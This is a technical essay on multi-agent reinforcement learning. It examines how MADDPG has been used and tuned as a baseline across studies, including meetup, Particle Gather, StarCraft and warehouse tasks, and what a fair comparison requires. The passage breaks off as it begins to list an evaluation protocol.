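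The researchers also tested the best policy of each method on altered grids, for 30 episodes each. The altered Meetup grids included one with walls in 10% of the open space, one with five landmarks and one with a single landmark. The attention agents did at least as well as the baselines on every altered grid except a version of StagHunt without stags. The single-landmark grid could help diagnose MADDPG's trouble, because it removes the choice of where to meet. A team that does badly there has difficulty navigating or cannot cope with the unfamiliar layout, so better coordination would not help it much.

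### Four methods, several differences

The four methods differ as follows.

| | MADDPG | Independent PPO | Attention only | Joint attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Off-policy | On-policy | On-policy | On-policy |
| Critic | Centralised | Local | Local | Local |
| Memory | None | LSTM | LSTM | LSTM |
| Attention layer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for shared attention | No | No | No | Yes |
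| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Lee and colleagues chose their own settings by a grid search over the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over each batch, numbers and sizes of layers, and the weight and schedule of the attention reward. They report the ranges but not the values they tried. Even two values for each of these nine settings would make a full grid of 512 combinations. A run took one to three days on one machine, so the search either used a lot of computing time or covered only part of the grid.

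The MADDPG baseline used OpenAI's code with its default training settings but not its default network. Its network came from the paper's independent PPO agents, with the LSTM removed, so MADDPG's default learning rate was used to train a convolutional network.

I would question the learning rate of 0.01 first. Suppose the grid measures 10 by 10. The convolutional layer has 64 filters and keeps the size of the grid, so it passes 6,400 numbers to the next layer. If they are all about 1 in size, Adam's first update at this rate can change the input to a unit in that layer by 64, compared with about 0.7 for a whole critic's input in Spread. The real change would be smaller because many of the numbers will be close to zero. Even so, a critic that takes in three such observations is very different from the networks for which 0.01 worked. The PPO agents trained nearly the same network at a rate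 100 times lower. Different algorithms can need different rates, but the rendezvous study, which shares three authors with the meetup study, had already used 0.0005 for MADDPG itself.

The quick early progress and later plateau in the results could come from a learning rate that is too high, a failure to coordinate, or MADDPG's difficulty with discrete moves in grid worlds, and the learning curves alone don't show which. OpenAI's trainer outputs a blend of moves, whereas an agent in Minigrid has to pick one, and Lee and colleagues do not describe how they converted between the two. If the buffer stored the blend while the grid carried out a single move, the critic learned from actions that no agent had taken.

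### Three puzzling numbers

Some of the reported settings look odd, but only one of them suggests a problem with the MADDPG run.

Lee and colleagues give a target rate $\tau$ of 0.99, while the 2017 paper gives 0.01. These are almost certainly the same setting under opposite conventions. In the 2017 paper, $\tau$ is the share of the new weights mixed in at each update, but in many programs it is the share of the old weights kept. Under the 2017 convention, a rate of 0.99 would replace nearly the whole target network at each update and defeat its purpose.

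They also describe the replay buffer as the last 1,024 episodes, probably because they mistook the released code's minimum for its capacity. If they really did limit the buffer, its contents would have turned over about three times between evaluations. The stored actions of teammates would then have stayed recent, which might even have helped MADDPG, but this would not have been the default setting.

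The third number concerns the researchers' own method. Their search covered learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, but the final rate was 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest value searched. Either one of these figures is a misprint or they kept tuning after the search. If they kept tuning, their method received more tuning than the paper reports, which widens the gap in tuning effort between it and MADDPG.

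### Why they set up MADDPG this way

Lee and colleagues chose MADDPG because it is a popular method with a centralised critic, and they used its inventors' code. They also cite a benchmarking paper that found it better than QMIX on the kind of coordinated navigation they were studying. This supports comparing against MADDPG, but is little evidence about its settings. Success in the particle world also doesn't necessarily carry over to a grid, where Papoudakis and colleagues found MADDPG markedly worse.

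They say they removed the LSTM because the agents can see the whole grid and so do not need memory to solve the tasks. They also say that the LSTM in their own network mainly gives the attention heads context. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they defend the LSTM on the grounds that the other agents' policies are unknown and that remembering past behaviour helps an agent to model them. This second argument also applies to MADDPG's agents. If a teammate is halfway between two landmarks, its current position does not show where it is going, but its last few positions might.

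It is unclear how much this hurt MADDPG. *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* shows that memory can be decisive when agents see less. Its agents knew only their own position and the goal unless a teammate chose to communicate, and ordinary MADDPG did not even learn to move towards the goal. Adding a recurrent critic helped, but a recurrent actor alone did not. In Meetup everyone's position is always visible, so the harm was probably much smaller.

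### Which conclusions need MADDPG

The claim that joint attention outperforms "a competitive centralized critic baseline" depends entirely on the MADDPG run. MADDPG differs from the joint-attention agents in every row of the table above, and only the joint-attention agents had settings chosen for these tasks. MADDPG's worse performance is therefore weak evidence about centralised critics. Lee and colleagues argue separately that such critics become inaccurate and impractical as teams grow, but a comparison with two or three agents cannot test that.

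The central claim, that rewarding shared attention helps agents coordinate, depends on the comparison between the last two columns, where the network and learning algorithm are the same and only the extra reward differs. That comparison would still be valid if a tuned MADDPG had outperformed every other method on Meetup.

The comparison used only five sets of agents per method, and the search included two settings, the weight and schedule of the attention reward, that the attention-only agents do not have. If the researchers chose the shared settings by the scores of the joint-attention agents, those agents had a small advantage. This could explain a modest lead on Meetup, but it is less likely to explain the result on StagHunt, where only one group caught stags. The choice of divergence does not seem to matter, since two alternatives gave similar results on Meetup.

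The benefit of the attention layer itself rests on the comparison with independent PPO, which also does without MADDPG.

### Rendezvous without landmarks

Other gathering tasks help show what is difficult for MADDPG. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multiagent Rendezvous*, Wang and colleagues had two wheeled robots meet at any location. The reward was minus the distance between the robots, or 0 once they were close enough. Each robot received the approximate positions of both robots and 222 distance readings from a laser scanner.

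The paper's own method, hierarchical predictive planning (HPP), starts with robots that can already drive to a given point. Each robot learns to predict how it and its partner would move towards a shared goal. It then simulates several possible meeting points and heads for the most promising one, repeating this every 10 steps.

The MADDPG policy used in the comparison was the best of the ten mentioned earlier, three of which had failed to converge. In an open space, it brought the robots together faster than HPP did. With a wall between the robots, the two methods performed about equally. In a room full of obstacles, MADDPG failed completely, and its robots turned in circles. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to use the positions and ignore the laser.

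If so, MADDPG's robots had little trouble agreeing where to meet but lacked the ability to drive around furniture. HPP got that ability from its pretrained driving policy. Its prediction models also learned from 50,000 recorded trips, or about 5 million steps if each trip lasted a full episode, while MADDPG took a million steps to converge. The comparison is useful for someone choosing a system for real robots, but it measures coordination and navigation together.

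If 30% of MADDPG runs also failed on Meetup, a group of five runs would contain at least one failure 83% of the time, which would lower the average score. But Lee and colleagues describe MADDPG as more stable than independent PPO, so a few failed runs are probably not the main reason for its low scores.

### Particle Gather and the cost of going alone

MADDPG did much worse in a task that penalizes arriving alone. In *Negotiated Reasoning*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it on Particle Gather, which has two particles and one fixed landmark. If both particles reach the landmark, the team gets 5. If only one does, every agent loses 2. Otherwise the reward is 0. To make the task harder, two agents control each particle, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical.

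After 5,000 episodes of 25 steps, MADDPG scored 0.00, the score a team gets by staying away from the landmark. The new method, SVNR, scored 4.76. Three of the other four baselines scored below zero.

A one-shot version shows why staying away is tempting. Let each particle choose once whether to go or stay. The team's reward is:

| | Partner goes | Partner stays |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 5 | −2 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

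If the partner goes with probability $p$, going is worth $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ on average. Staying is worth $-2p$, because the team also loses when the partner arrives alone. The difference is

$$(7p - 2) - (-2p) = 9p - 2$$

Going is therefore better than staying only if $p$ is above 2/9, or about 22%. An untrained particle is unlikely to be at a small landmark that often. At $p = 0.05$, going is worse than staying by 1.55, so each particle learns to keep away, which makes going even worse for the other.

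When two agents share control of a particle, each has to be more reliable. Suppose each of the four agents independently does its part with probability $q$, and a particle arrives only if both of its agents do. The other particle then arrives with probability $q^2$, which exceeds 2/9 only when $q$ is above 0.47.

MADDPG's replay buffer can prolong the problem because the actor update uses the partner's stored actions, so the partner's probability of going is averaged over the past. If the partner went 10% of the time in the oldest 80% of the stored data and 40% of the time in the rest, the average is 16%. Going would now be worthwhile, but the update still pushes the policy away from it. Sheng and colleagues likewise blame MADDPG's reliance on the other agents' past actions.

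The SVNR paper reports that all methods had tuned hyperparameters, but it gives details only of the 50-trial search for its own method. Training was also short, and its 125,000 steps would allow at most 1,250 updates at MADDPG's default interval. SVNR's agents also share random numbers when they act, a form of communication that MADDPG's agents lack. These factors may partly explain the size of the gap, but the 2/9 threshold comes from the rewards and doesn't depend on the settings.

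Meetup has no such threshold. An agent that reaches a landmark first is not penalized for waiting there, and it has usually received some reward for approaching. In a one-shot version with two landmarks and a reward only for matching, the better choice is whichever landmark the partner picks more than half the time, so even a slight preference tends to lead both agents to choose the same landmark. The problem that kept MADDPG at zero in Particle Gather therefore cannot explain its plateau in Meetup, which makes the untuned learning rate and the handling of discrete moves more plausible explanations.

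## How MADDPG ranks when rival methods are tuned too

When researchers tune MADDPG along with its rivals, it performs fairly well on the cooperative particle tasks and badly almost everywhere else. Some of its worst results come from grid worlds, so better settings alone might not have made it perform well in Meetup.

### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Alongside MADDPG they trained COMA, VDN, QMIX, MAPPO, independent PPO, independent Q-learning and two forms of advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method that lacks PPO's limit on policy changes. The two forms are IA2C, which gives each agent a critic with local information, and MAA2C, which uses a centralised critic.

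Each algorithm had a separate grid search in each suite of tasks. In the particle world, the search used Speaker-Listener, with three seeds per combination of settings, and the best settings were reused on the other particle tasks. The final runs used five seeds. Off-policy methods trained for 2 million steps on the particle and foraging tasks and 4 million on the StarCraft and warehouse tasks, while on-policy methods trained for ten times as many.

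The next table gives the average return at each method's best evaluation point, with MADDPG's rank among the nine methods. Adversary is the physical deception task and Tag is predator-prey. Both use fixed opponents pretrained with MADDPG.

| Task | MADDPG, shared parameters | Best method, shared | MADDPG, separate parameters | Best method, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | −13.56 (6th) | −10.68, MAPPO | −12.73 (2nd) | −11.59, QMIX |
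| Spread | −141.70 (8th) | −126.62, QMIX | −136.73 (6th) | −128.64, MAPPO |
| Adversary | 8.97 (8th) | 12.17, independent PPO | 8.81 (9th) | 12.04, MAPPO |
| Tag | 12.50 (8th) | 31.18, QMIX | 2.82 (9th) | 26.88, QMIX |

Lowe and colleagues published MADDPG with separate parameters for each agent, and in that form it does much better on the two cooperative tasks than its overall reputation suggests. On Speaker-Listener, its score was not significantly different from QMIX's. Its average score over all of training, −17.79, was the best of the nine methods, even though the on-policy methods had ten times as many steps to improve theirs. On Spread, its average over training ranked fifth, ahead of the other three off-policy methods.

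The gap on Spread may also be larger than it looks. If the returns use OpenAI's original reward for one agent, each includes the constant −75 for self-collisions. Removing it would widen MADDPG's deficit relative to QMIX, with shared parameters, from 12% to 29%.

Sharing parameters raised returns on average in every suite except the matrix games. It helped MADDPG a lot on Tag but lowered its return by about 5 points on Spread, so a study that runs only the shared version may understate MADDPG's performance on Spread.

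Outside the particle world the results are poor in either form.

| Task | MADDPG, shared | MADDPG, separate | Best method, shared | Best method, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 2s_vs_1sc, 2 agents | 13.14 | 10.35 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| StarCraft 3s_vs_5z, 3 agents | 5.99 | 6.21 | 21.15 | 15.13 |
| StarCraft corridor, 6 agents | 5.85 | 6.57 | 18.59 | 15.12 |
| StarCraft 3s5z, 8 agents | 12.04 | 15.05 | 20.39 | 19.77 |
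| StarCraft MMM2, 10 agents | 3.96 | 4.92 | 18.49 | 16.20 |
| Foraging 8×8, 2 agents | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging 8×8, 2 agents, short sight | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging 10×10, 3 agents | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging 10×10, 3 agents, short sight | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Foraging 15×15, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Foraging 15×15, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
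| Foraging 15×15, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 agents | 0.44 | 0.24 | 21.16 | 17.48 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 agents | 0.54 | 0.44 | 49.42 | 38.74 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 agents | 0.18 | 0.16 | 27.00 | 13.78 |

With shared parameters, MADDPG won 21% of its battles on 2s_vs_1sc, 15% on 3s5z and none on the other three StarCraft maps.

The remaining six tasks are matrix games repeated for 25 steps, and they hardly separate the methods. In Climbing, which has the same rewards as the Climb Game, the best pair of actions earns 11 per step, or 275 per episode. MADDPG averaged 170, which is what four runs at 7 per step and one at 6 would give. Independent Q-learning had the highest average with shared parameters, at 195. Its wide spread fits two runs at 11 per step, one at 7 and two at 5, so its lead may be due to two lucky seeds.

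### Is the Gumbel-Softmax to blame?

Papoudakis and colleagues attribute MADDPG's low scores in the grid worlds to the bias of the Gumbel-Softmax. The warehouse results don't support that as the whole explanation, because independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX don't use the Gumbel-Softmax and also scored below 1 on every warehouse task. With two robots and shared parameters, MADDPG's 0.44 was the best score among the four off-policy methods.

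The later experiments of Tilbury and colleagues also point to something else. Their baseline MADDPG kept the ordinary estimator and took most of its settings from this benchmark, but it trained for 5 to 7.5 million steps. On what appear to be the same tasks, it scored much higher:

| Task | MADDPG in the benchmark, shared | Tilbury and colleagues' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging 8×8, 2 agents | 0.46 | 1.00 |
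| Foraging 10×10, 3 agents | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Foraging 15×15, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Warehouse, 2 agents | 0.44 | 1.37 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents | 0.54 | 2.68 |

Longer training is the obvious explanation, though the two programs may also differ in other ways. On the smallest foraging task, the extra steps would lift MADDPG from near the bottom to a tie for first. In the warehouse, it would still be far behind MAPPO.

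The grid search tested learning rates of only 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0005. On Speaker-Listener, MADDPG did best at 0.0005, with and without sharing. Since that was the highest rate tested, a higher one might have done better, and the published default of 0.01 is 20 times as high. Several rivals also did best at 0.0005, so the narrow range may have limited their results too.

For foraging, the hyperparameter search used the 15×15 task with three agents, where MADDPG scored only 0.10 even at its best settings. When a method cannot learn a task, a search on that task mostly compares failed runs, so the settings it selects may be no better than the others on easier tasks.

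### The tenfold sample allowance

Papoudakis and colleagues justify the extra steps for on-policy methods by arguing that these methods cannot reuse old data and are not generally slower if the simulator is reasonably fast. Whether this is fair depends on whether environment steps or running time is scarcer.

The comparison is unequal if measured only by samples, since MAPPO trained on 800,000 episodes of Spread and MADDPG on 80,000. For MADDPG, 80,000 episodes is not especially few, because OpenAI's script stops at 60,000 by default, but Chen's results suggest that harder particle tasks can take several hundred thousand.

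The budgets can look equal if we count updates instead of steps. If an off-policy method updates after every 25-step episode and an on-policy method updates after every ten episodes, the first makes 80,000 rounds of updates in two million steps and the second makes the same number in 20 million. PPO made four passes over each batch in this benchmark, so it would make 320,000 passes in total. Other update intervals would give different counts, so equal updates are not a neutral standard either.

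The benchmark's own measurements give a rough idea of computing time. The table covers only the simulator, run on one processor thread, and excludes network training.

| Task | Time per step | Off-policy run | On-policy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | 0.085 ms | 3 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Spread | 0.439 ms | 15 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 agents | 0.798 ms | 53 minutes | 8.9 hours |
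| StarCraft corridor | 2.489 ms | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

An extra two hours on Spread is easy to accept, but an extra day per run on corridor is harder to justify. On a robot that takes ten steps a second, 18 million extra steps would take about three weeks. Allowing the extra steps suits researchers who use fast simulators and care about final performance. Researchers whose data is hard to collect need the scores at equal steps.

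All four off-policy methods had the same number of steps, so differences in step allowance don't affect their ranking. With separate parameters, MADDPG came second to QMIX on Speaker-Listener and Spread, and last of the four on Adversary and Tag.

The step allowance also doesn't explain every loss to an on-policy method. On the smallest foraging task, IA2C averaged 0.97 across 41 evaluations over 20 million steps, so it can have scored badly in only one or two of them. If its score rose steadily, it was above 0.6 after 2 million steps, when MADDPG's best score was still no higher than 0.46.

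### MAPPO against a tuned MADDPG

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* reports that PPO reached competitive scores with about as many steps as the off-policy methods. This challenges the assumption that MAPPO needs more data than those methods, which was the basis for giving it extra. If this result holds generally, Papoudakis and colleagues gave MAPPO far more data than it needed.

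The study tests MADDPG in only one of its four suites, the particle world. On Spread, Reference and Speaker-Listener, with ten seeds each, MAPPO performed much like QMIX. The text reports an advantage for MAPPO over MADDPG only on Speaker-Listener, and the scores appear only in a chart. Independent PPO did about as well as the centralised off-policy methods, though it ended slightly below MAPPO on Speaker-Listener and Reference.

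The earlier benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues found the opposite order on Speaker-Listener, with MADDPG scoring −12.73 and MAPPO −14.35, although both studies trained separate networks on this task. MAPPO's average had a 95% interval of ±3.56, so five seeds were too few to establish which method was better.

The MADDPG baseline was a new implementation with its own grid search. Yu, Velu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials of The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, list the values they tried:

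| | MADDPG | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 4 | 4 |
| Target rates | 3 | Not applicable |
| Passes over each batch | Not applicable | 4 |
| Ways of splitting a batch | Not applicable | 3 |
| Clipping strengths | Not applicable | 6 |
| Activation functions | 2 | 2 |
| Scales for initial weights | 2 | 2 |
| Network types | 2 | 2 |
| All combinations | 96 | 2,304 |

The main paper describes the searches as equivalent in size, but the full grids differ in size. The team may have tried only some of MAPPO's combinations, which could have made the number of trials equal, but the listed ranges don't show how many combinations were tried.

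The MADDPG baseline was otherwise set up generously, with recurrent networks for its agents and normalised rewards. Value normalisation had proved critical for MAPPO on Spread, where returns range from below −200 to 0. OpenAI's MADDPG trainer has no comparable normalisation.

MADDPG also updated more often than MAPPO. For every million steps on Spread, MADDPG made 40,000 updates, one per episode, each using 32 episodes drawn from the buffer. MAPPO collected 3,200 steps at a time and trained on them ten times, which comes to about 3,100 updates. MADDPG used each transition about 32 times, compared with 10 times for MAPPO. If MAPPO matched MADDPG on equal samples, it did so with about a thirteenth of the updates, so this comparison doesn't support the usual argument that off-policy methods get more out of each sample.

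Parameter sharing could matter more than the choice of algorithm in comparisons like this. Yu and colleagues ran MAPPO with both shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft maps. With separate networks, its median win rate fell from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2 and from 88.3% to 11.4% on another hard map. A comparison between MAPPO with shared networks and the 2017 form of MADDPG may mostly measure the effect of parameter sharing.

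The study tested only discrete actions, a limitation that its conclusion acknowledges. It therefore says nothing about continuous control.

### The same search for every method

Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did test continuous actions, and their tuning was more clearly equal. For each method on each task, they drew 50 random configurations and trained each with three seeds. They then retrained the best configuration with ten seeds for twice as long, 30,000 episodes of 100 steps. Their own methods had more settings to tune, but they tried no more configurations for them.

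Both methods add a term to MADDPG's objective. TeamReg trains agents to predict their teammates' actions and to be predictable themselves. CoachReg gives each agent four sub-policies, and a central "coach" network, used only during training, pushes all agents to switch between them at the same time.

The four tasks are modified versions of the particle-world tasks, with sparse rewards. In Spread, the team earns 1 per step for each covered landmark and loses 1 for each collision. In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring must deflect a falling ball towards a target. Compromise also ties two agents together, but each has its own landmark to reach. In Chase, two predators must trap a prey that follows fixed rules. The table gives mean returns with standard errors.

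| Task | DDPG | MADDPG | MADDPG, shared | TeamReg | CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 133 ± 12 | 159 ± 6 | 47 ± 8 | 216 ± 12 | 210 ± 12 |
| Bounce | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Compromise | 19.1 ± 1.2 | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.5 | 8.8 ± 0.9 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Chase | 727 ± 87 | 834 ± 80 | 980 ± 64 | 917 ± 90 | 949 ± 54 |

Tuned MADDPG almost never beat tuned DDPG significantly. The largest difference, on Spread, was just under two standard errors. MADDPG scored 159 on that task, about half the maximum of 300, so it had learned something, but DDPG, whose critic uses only local information, had learned nearly as much. Roy and colleagues argue that a centralised critic can reinforce good joint behaviour only after the agents have found it by chance, which seldom happens when rewards are sparse.

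CoachReg's lead over MADDPG is convincing on Spread and Compromise, at roughly four standard errors on Spread and eight on Compromise. With ten seeds, its lead on Bounce and Chase could be due to chance. Even on Spread, the coach may contribute little to the lead, because a version with sub-policies but no coach scored 221.

This is much stronger evidence for a new method than a win over MADDPG at its default settings, since MADDPG received the same tuning. The MADDPG baseline is also somewhat improved, because its actor update takes teammates' actions from their target networks instead of the replay buffer. This avoids most of the staleness that Peng and colleagues criticised.

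The next table compares the winning settings for Spread, taken from the separate-parameter version in the nine-algorithm benchmark, with the published defaults and the choices in the other two studies.

| | 2017 defaults | Nine-algorithm benchmark | MAPPO study | Equal random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |
| Critic's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.0017 |
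| Highest actor's rate tried | – | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Target rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| Memory in the actor | No | Yes | Yes | No |

All three chose a learning rate for the actor at least 14 times lower than the default of 0.01, but none tested the default itself, so they don't show that it is bad on these tasks. Only the random search varied the actor's and critic's rates separately. On three of its four tasks, MADDPG did best when the critic's rate was 60 to 90 times the actor's. OpenAI's code uses a single rate for both, so tuning that rate can't find such a combination.

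### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

All of these scores are outdated because they come from particle tasks that predate MPE2, which has different rewards, and from versions of MAPPO and QMIX that researchers have since improved.

It is hard to find a 2025 or 2026 study that tunes MADDPG and its newer rivals equally on a named version of the particle world. Jensen and Goppelsroeder's 2026 comparison tests MADDPG only against their own variant of it and leaves most settings at the 2017 values. HATD3 and HASAC are the natural candidates for an up-to-date test. Both are off-policy methods with centralised critics, like MADDPG, but they update the agents one after another so that each can take account of the changes the others have just made. HATD3 builds on TD3, and HASAC adds a reward for keeping the policy random.

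Recent on-policy work starts from MAPPO. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, credit MAPPO with superior results on multi-agent benchmarks but object that it updates all agents at once. They study HAPPO, which updates agents in sequence. HAPPO corrects for the agents already updated by multiplying together the ratios of their new to old action probabilities, and this product can become very noisy.

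In Le and Ta's worked example, the expected product of ratios for the $m$-th agent is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, which is about 1 for the third agent, 9 for the eighth and 330 for the seventeenth. When they trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid divided among 17 agents, the variance of its learning signal reached a million. They address this by clipping the product. MADDPG doesn't use these ratios, so it avoids this problem, but results with two or three agents would not show the difference.

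### Why the ranking changes between suites

The type of action is one reason. OpenAI's trainer avoids the difficulty with discrete moves in the particle world by sending graded forces. The nine-algorithm benchmark uses discrete actions for the same tasks, so its MADDPG loses that advantage. In StarCraft, an agent must also choose which enemy to attack, and a blend of two targets is not a valid action.

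How often rewards arrive seems to matter at least as much. In the original Speaker-Listener task, which gives feedback at every step, MADDPG learns quickly and beats DDPG by a wide margin. With sparse rewards and continuous actions, its advantage over DDPG nearly disappears. In the warehouse task, a robot gets no reward until it has found, loaded and delivered a requested shelf, and every off-policy method failed, as did COMA. COMA is on-policy and had the full 40 million steps, so neither old data nor too few training steps can be the only cause. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that critics that estimate the value of joint actions need more frequent rewards than the warehouse provides. That could explain why COMA and MADDPG failed, but not why independent Q-learning did, since its networks use only local information.

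The effect of team size is harder to isolate, since tasks with more agents usually differ in other ways too. In StarCraft, MADDPG won some battles with eight agents on 3s5z and none with three on 3s_vs_5z, so team size doesn't determine its results there. The tiny warehouse task allows a cleaner comparison because it was run with both two and four robots. With four, MAPPO's deliveries per robot rose from 10.6 to 12.4 and MADDPG's fell from 0.22 to 0.14, but MADDPG delivered so little in both cases that its decline means almost nothing. When Roy and colleagues increased the number of agents in sparse Spread from three to six, none of their methods solved the task, so adding agents can also make a benchmark too hard to rank methods.

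## How papers use the baseline and what a fair comparison needs

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews how 75 conference and journal papers accepted between 2016 and 2022 evaluated cooperative methods. In these papers, MADDPG was the second most common algorithm after QMIX (35 papers), and the particle world was the second most common environment after StarCraft (37 papers).

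| What the papers did | Papers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Ran MADDPG | 25 |
| Used particle tasks | 33 |
| Tested in only one environment | 37 |
| Did not state the number of training runs | 22 |
| Gave no measure of spread | 26 |
| Had no ablation (a run without the new component) | 42 |
| Used a statistical test | 1 |

The 25 papers used more than one version of MADDPG. Gorsane and colleagues counted versions with shared parameters or memory as MADDPG, although parameter sharing alone can change the scores considerably.

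The surveyed papers used 25 different particle tasks. MADDPG ran most often on predator-prey (12 papers), Spread (10) and Speaker-Listener (5). In the 2017 results, MADDPG's advantage over DDPG was far clearer on Speaker-Listener than on the other two, so researchers have mostly used it on tasks where that advantage was small or doubtful.

Papers most often used five seeds on particle tasks. That is few for an algorithm whose runs sometimes fail outright. In a third of the papers, a reader cannot tell how much the runs varied.

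A fair comparison requires running the baseline again rather than copying its scores from earlier papers. Gorsane and colleagues compared published QMIX results on the StarCraft map MMM2 and found that the results still differed after accounting for the game version, training length and every other detail the papers gave.

### How the choice of tasks can reverse a ranking

The creators of the StarCraft benchmark published their raw data, which cover independent Q-learning, COMA, VDN and QMIX on 14 maps with five runs each. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed the original conclusion that QMIX was the best of the four. They then kept only six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), a typical selection in the literature. QMIX's advantage over VDN disappeared, and VDN seemed to learn from fewer samples than QMIX.

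They don't say how many other selections would have had the same effect, so the exercise shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. A reversal can happen without dishonesty, though. Suppose two methods are equally good and a coin toss decides which one leads on each task. If a team names three tasks in advance, its method leads on all three 12.5% of the time. If the team instead runs ten tasks, its method leads on at least three of them 95% of the time, and the team can report only those three.

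### Five papers from 2026

Five recent papers that use particle tasks give some idea of current practice, but they are too few to estimate how common any practice is. Two of them run MADDPG as a baseline, and both of these propose changes to MADDPG.

Jensen and Goppelsroeder kept most of the 2017 settings in their neighbourhood study "to allow for a better comparison". *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, by Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests two additions on predator-prey, against a prey trained beforehand. With the first, each actor also receives an estimate of every agent's last action, which a pretrained network infers from the current and previous observations. The second draws recent transitions from the replay buffer more often than old ones.

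Both additions appeared to beat MADDPG, but Walden and colleagues trained each method only once. They argue that the difference is real because the methods stayed in the same order when ranked by their highest episode reward so far, whereas equal methods would take the lead at random. This argument is mistaken because the highest reward so far can never fall, so an early leader tends to stay ahead even when the methods are equal. Among three identical methods with independent episode rewards, the one that leads halfway through also leads at the end two-thirds of the time.

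The inferred actions also give the actor information about the previous step, which actors in plain MADDPG don't get. Testing a version of MADDPG whose actors also receive the previous observation would show whether the inference network adds anything.

The other three papers do not use MADDPG as a baseline. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes OMAD, in which each agent produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise in eight steps. It compares OMAD with HATD3, HASAC and two multi-agent versions of existing diffusion methods. In *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange learned information about their possible actions before they choose. The paper's seven baselines include independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and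 Herrmann, 2026) adds energy use as a second objective to four particle tasks. It compares its method with three forms of PPO, a version of COMA called MO-COMA, and MO-MIX, an existing multi-objective method.

| | MADDPG a baseline? | Code and settings | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and Goppelsroeder | Yes | Own code, mostly 2017 settings, smaller buffer | 10 |
| Walden and colleagues | Yes, the only one | Adapted third-party code, close to 2017 settings but with a target rate of 0.02 | 1 |
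| Li and colleagues | No | Separate learning rate for OMAD on each task | 5, with standard deviations |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | One codebase, same training settings for all methods | 5, with standard deviations |
| Xia and Herrmann | No | 5 million steps for every method | Means with standard deviations |

The pattern fits Amato's 2024 judgement, in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, that MADDPG was no longer widely used. In this small sample, researchers still compare variants of MADDPG with the original, but they compare other kinds of method with newer algorithms.

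MADDPG is also still used outside the particle world. *CODA* (2026), a paper on learning from fixed data sets, trains simulated robots using MADDPG with an extra term that rewards imitating the data. In the same paper's simple two-agent games, the method called MADDPG does not use its critic to train the policies, which a reader would not guess from the name in a results table.

### What a win can establish

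A win over MADDPG may support any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the new method beats the 2017 code as released. Testing it requires running the original program with its default settings on a named version of the task, with enough random seeds. The result helps someone choose between the two packages. It is weak evidence about the algorithm if the task differs much from those for which Lowe and colleagues chose the settings, as in the meetup comparison.

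A paper that claims to beat MADDPG as an algorithm needs to compare against a tuned MADDPG. The hyperparameter search should be run on the same task and include the published defaults. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow. The final scores should come from new seeds, because the winner of a search is partly lucky. Among 30 equally good configurations with one run each, the best will on average score about two standard deviations above the mean.

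Most authors want to claim that their method wins because of the component they invented. The evidence for this is an ablation, in which the same method runs without that component, and it doesn't require MADDPG. Xia and Herrmann's results show how much the choice of comparison can matter. They score each method by hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied its trade-offs between the two objectives are. On Spread, their best variant reached 1,595 and MO-MIX 1,213, a lead of 31%. But MO-COMA, which assigns credit in the same way and lacks only the new way of adapting each agent's priorities, reached 1,570. The new component therefore accounts for a lead of 1.6% on Spread, and only 0.4% on another task, Line. MO-MIX also had to use discretised actions, so the 31% lead isn't purely due to the difference between algorithms.

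### A protocol

Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per method, 95% confidence intervals, published code and raw data, and the same computing budget for tuning every baseline. For a comparison with MADDPG on particle tasks, a workable protocol would be:

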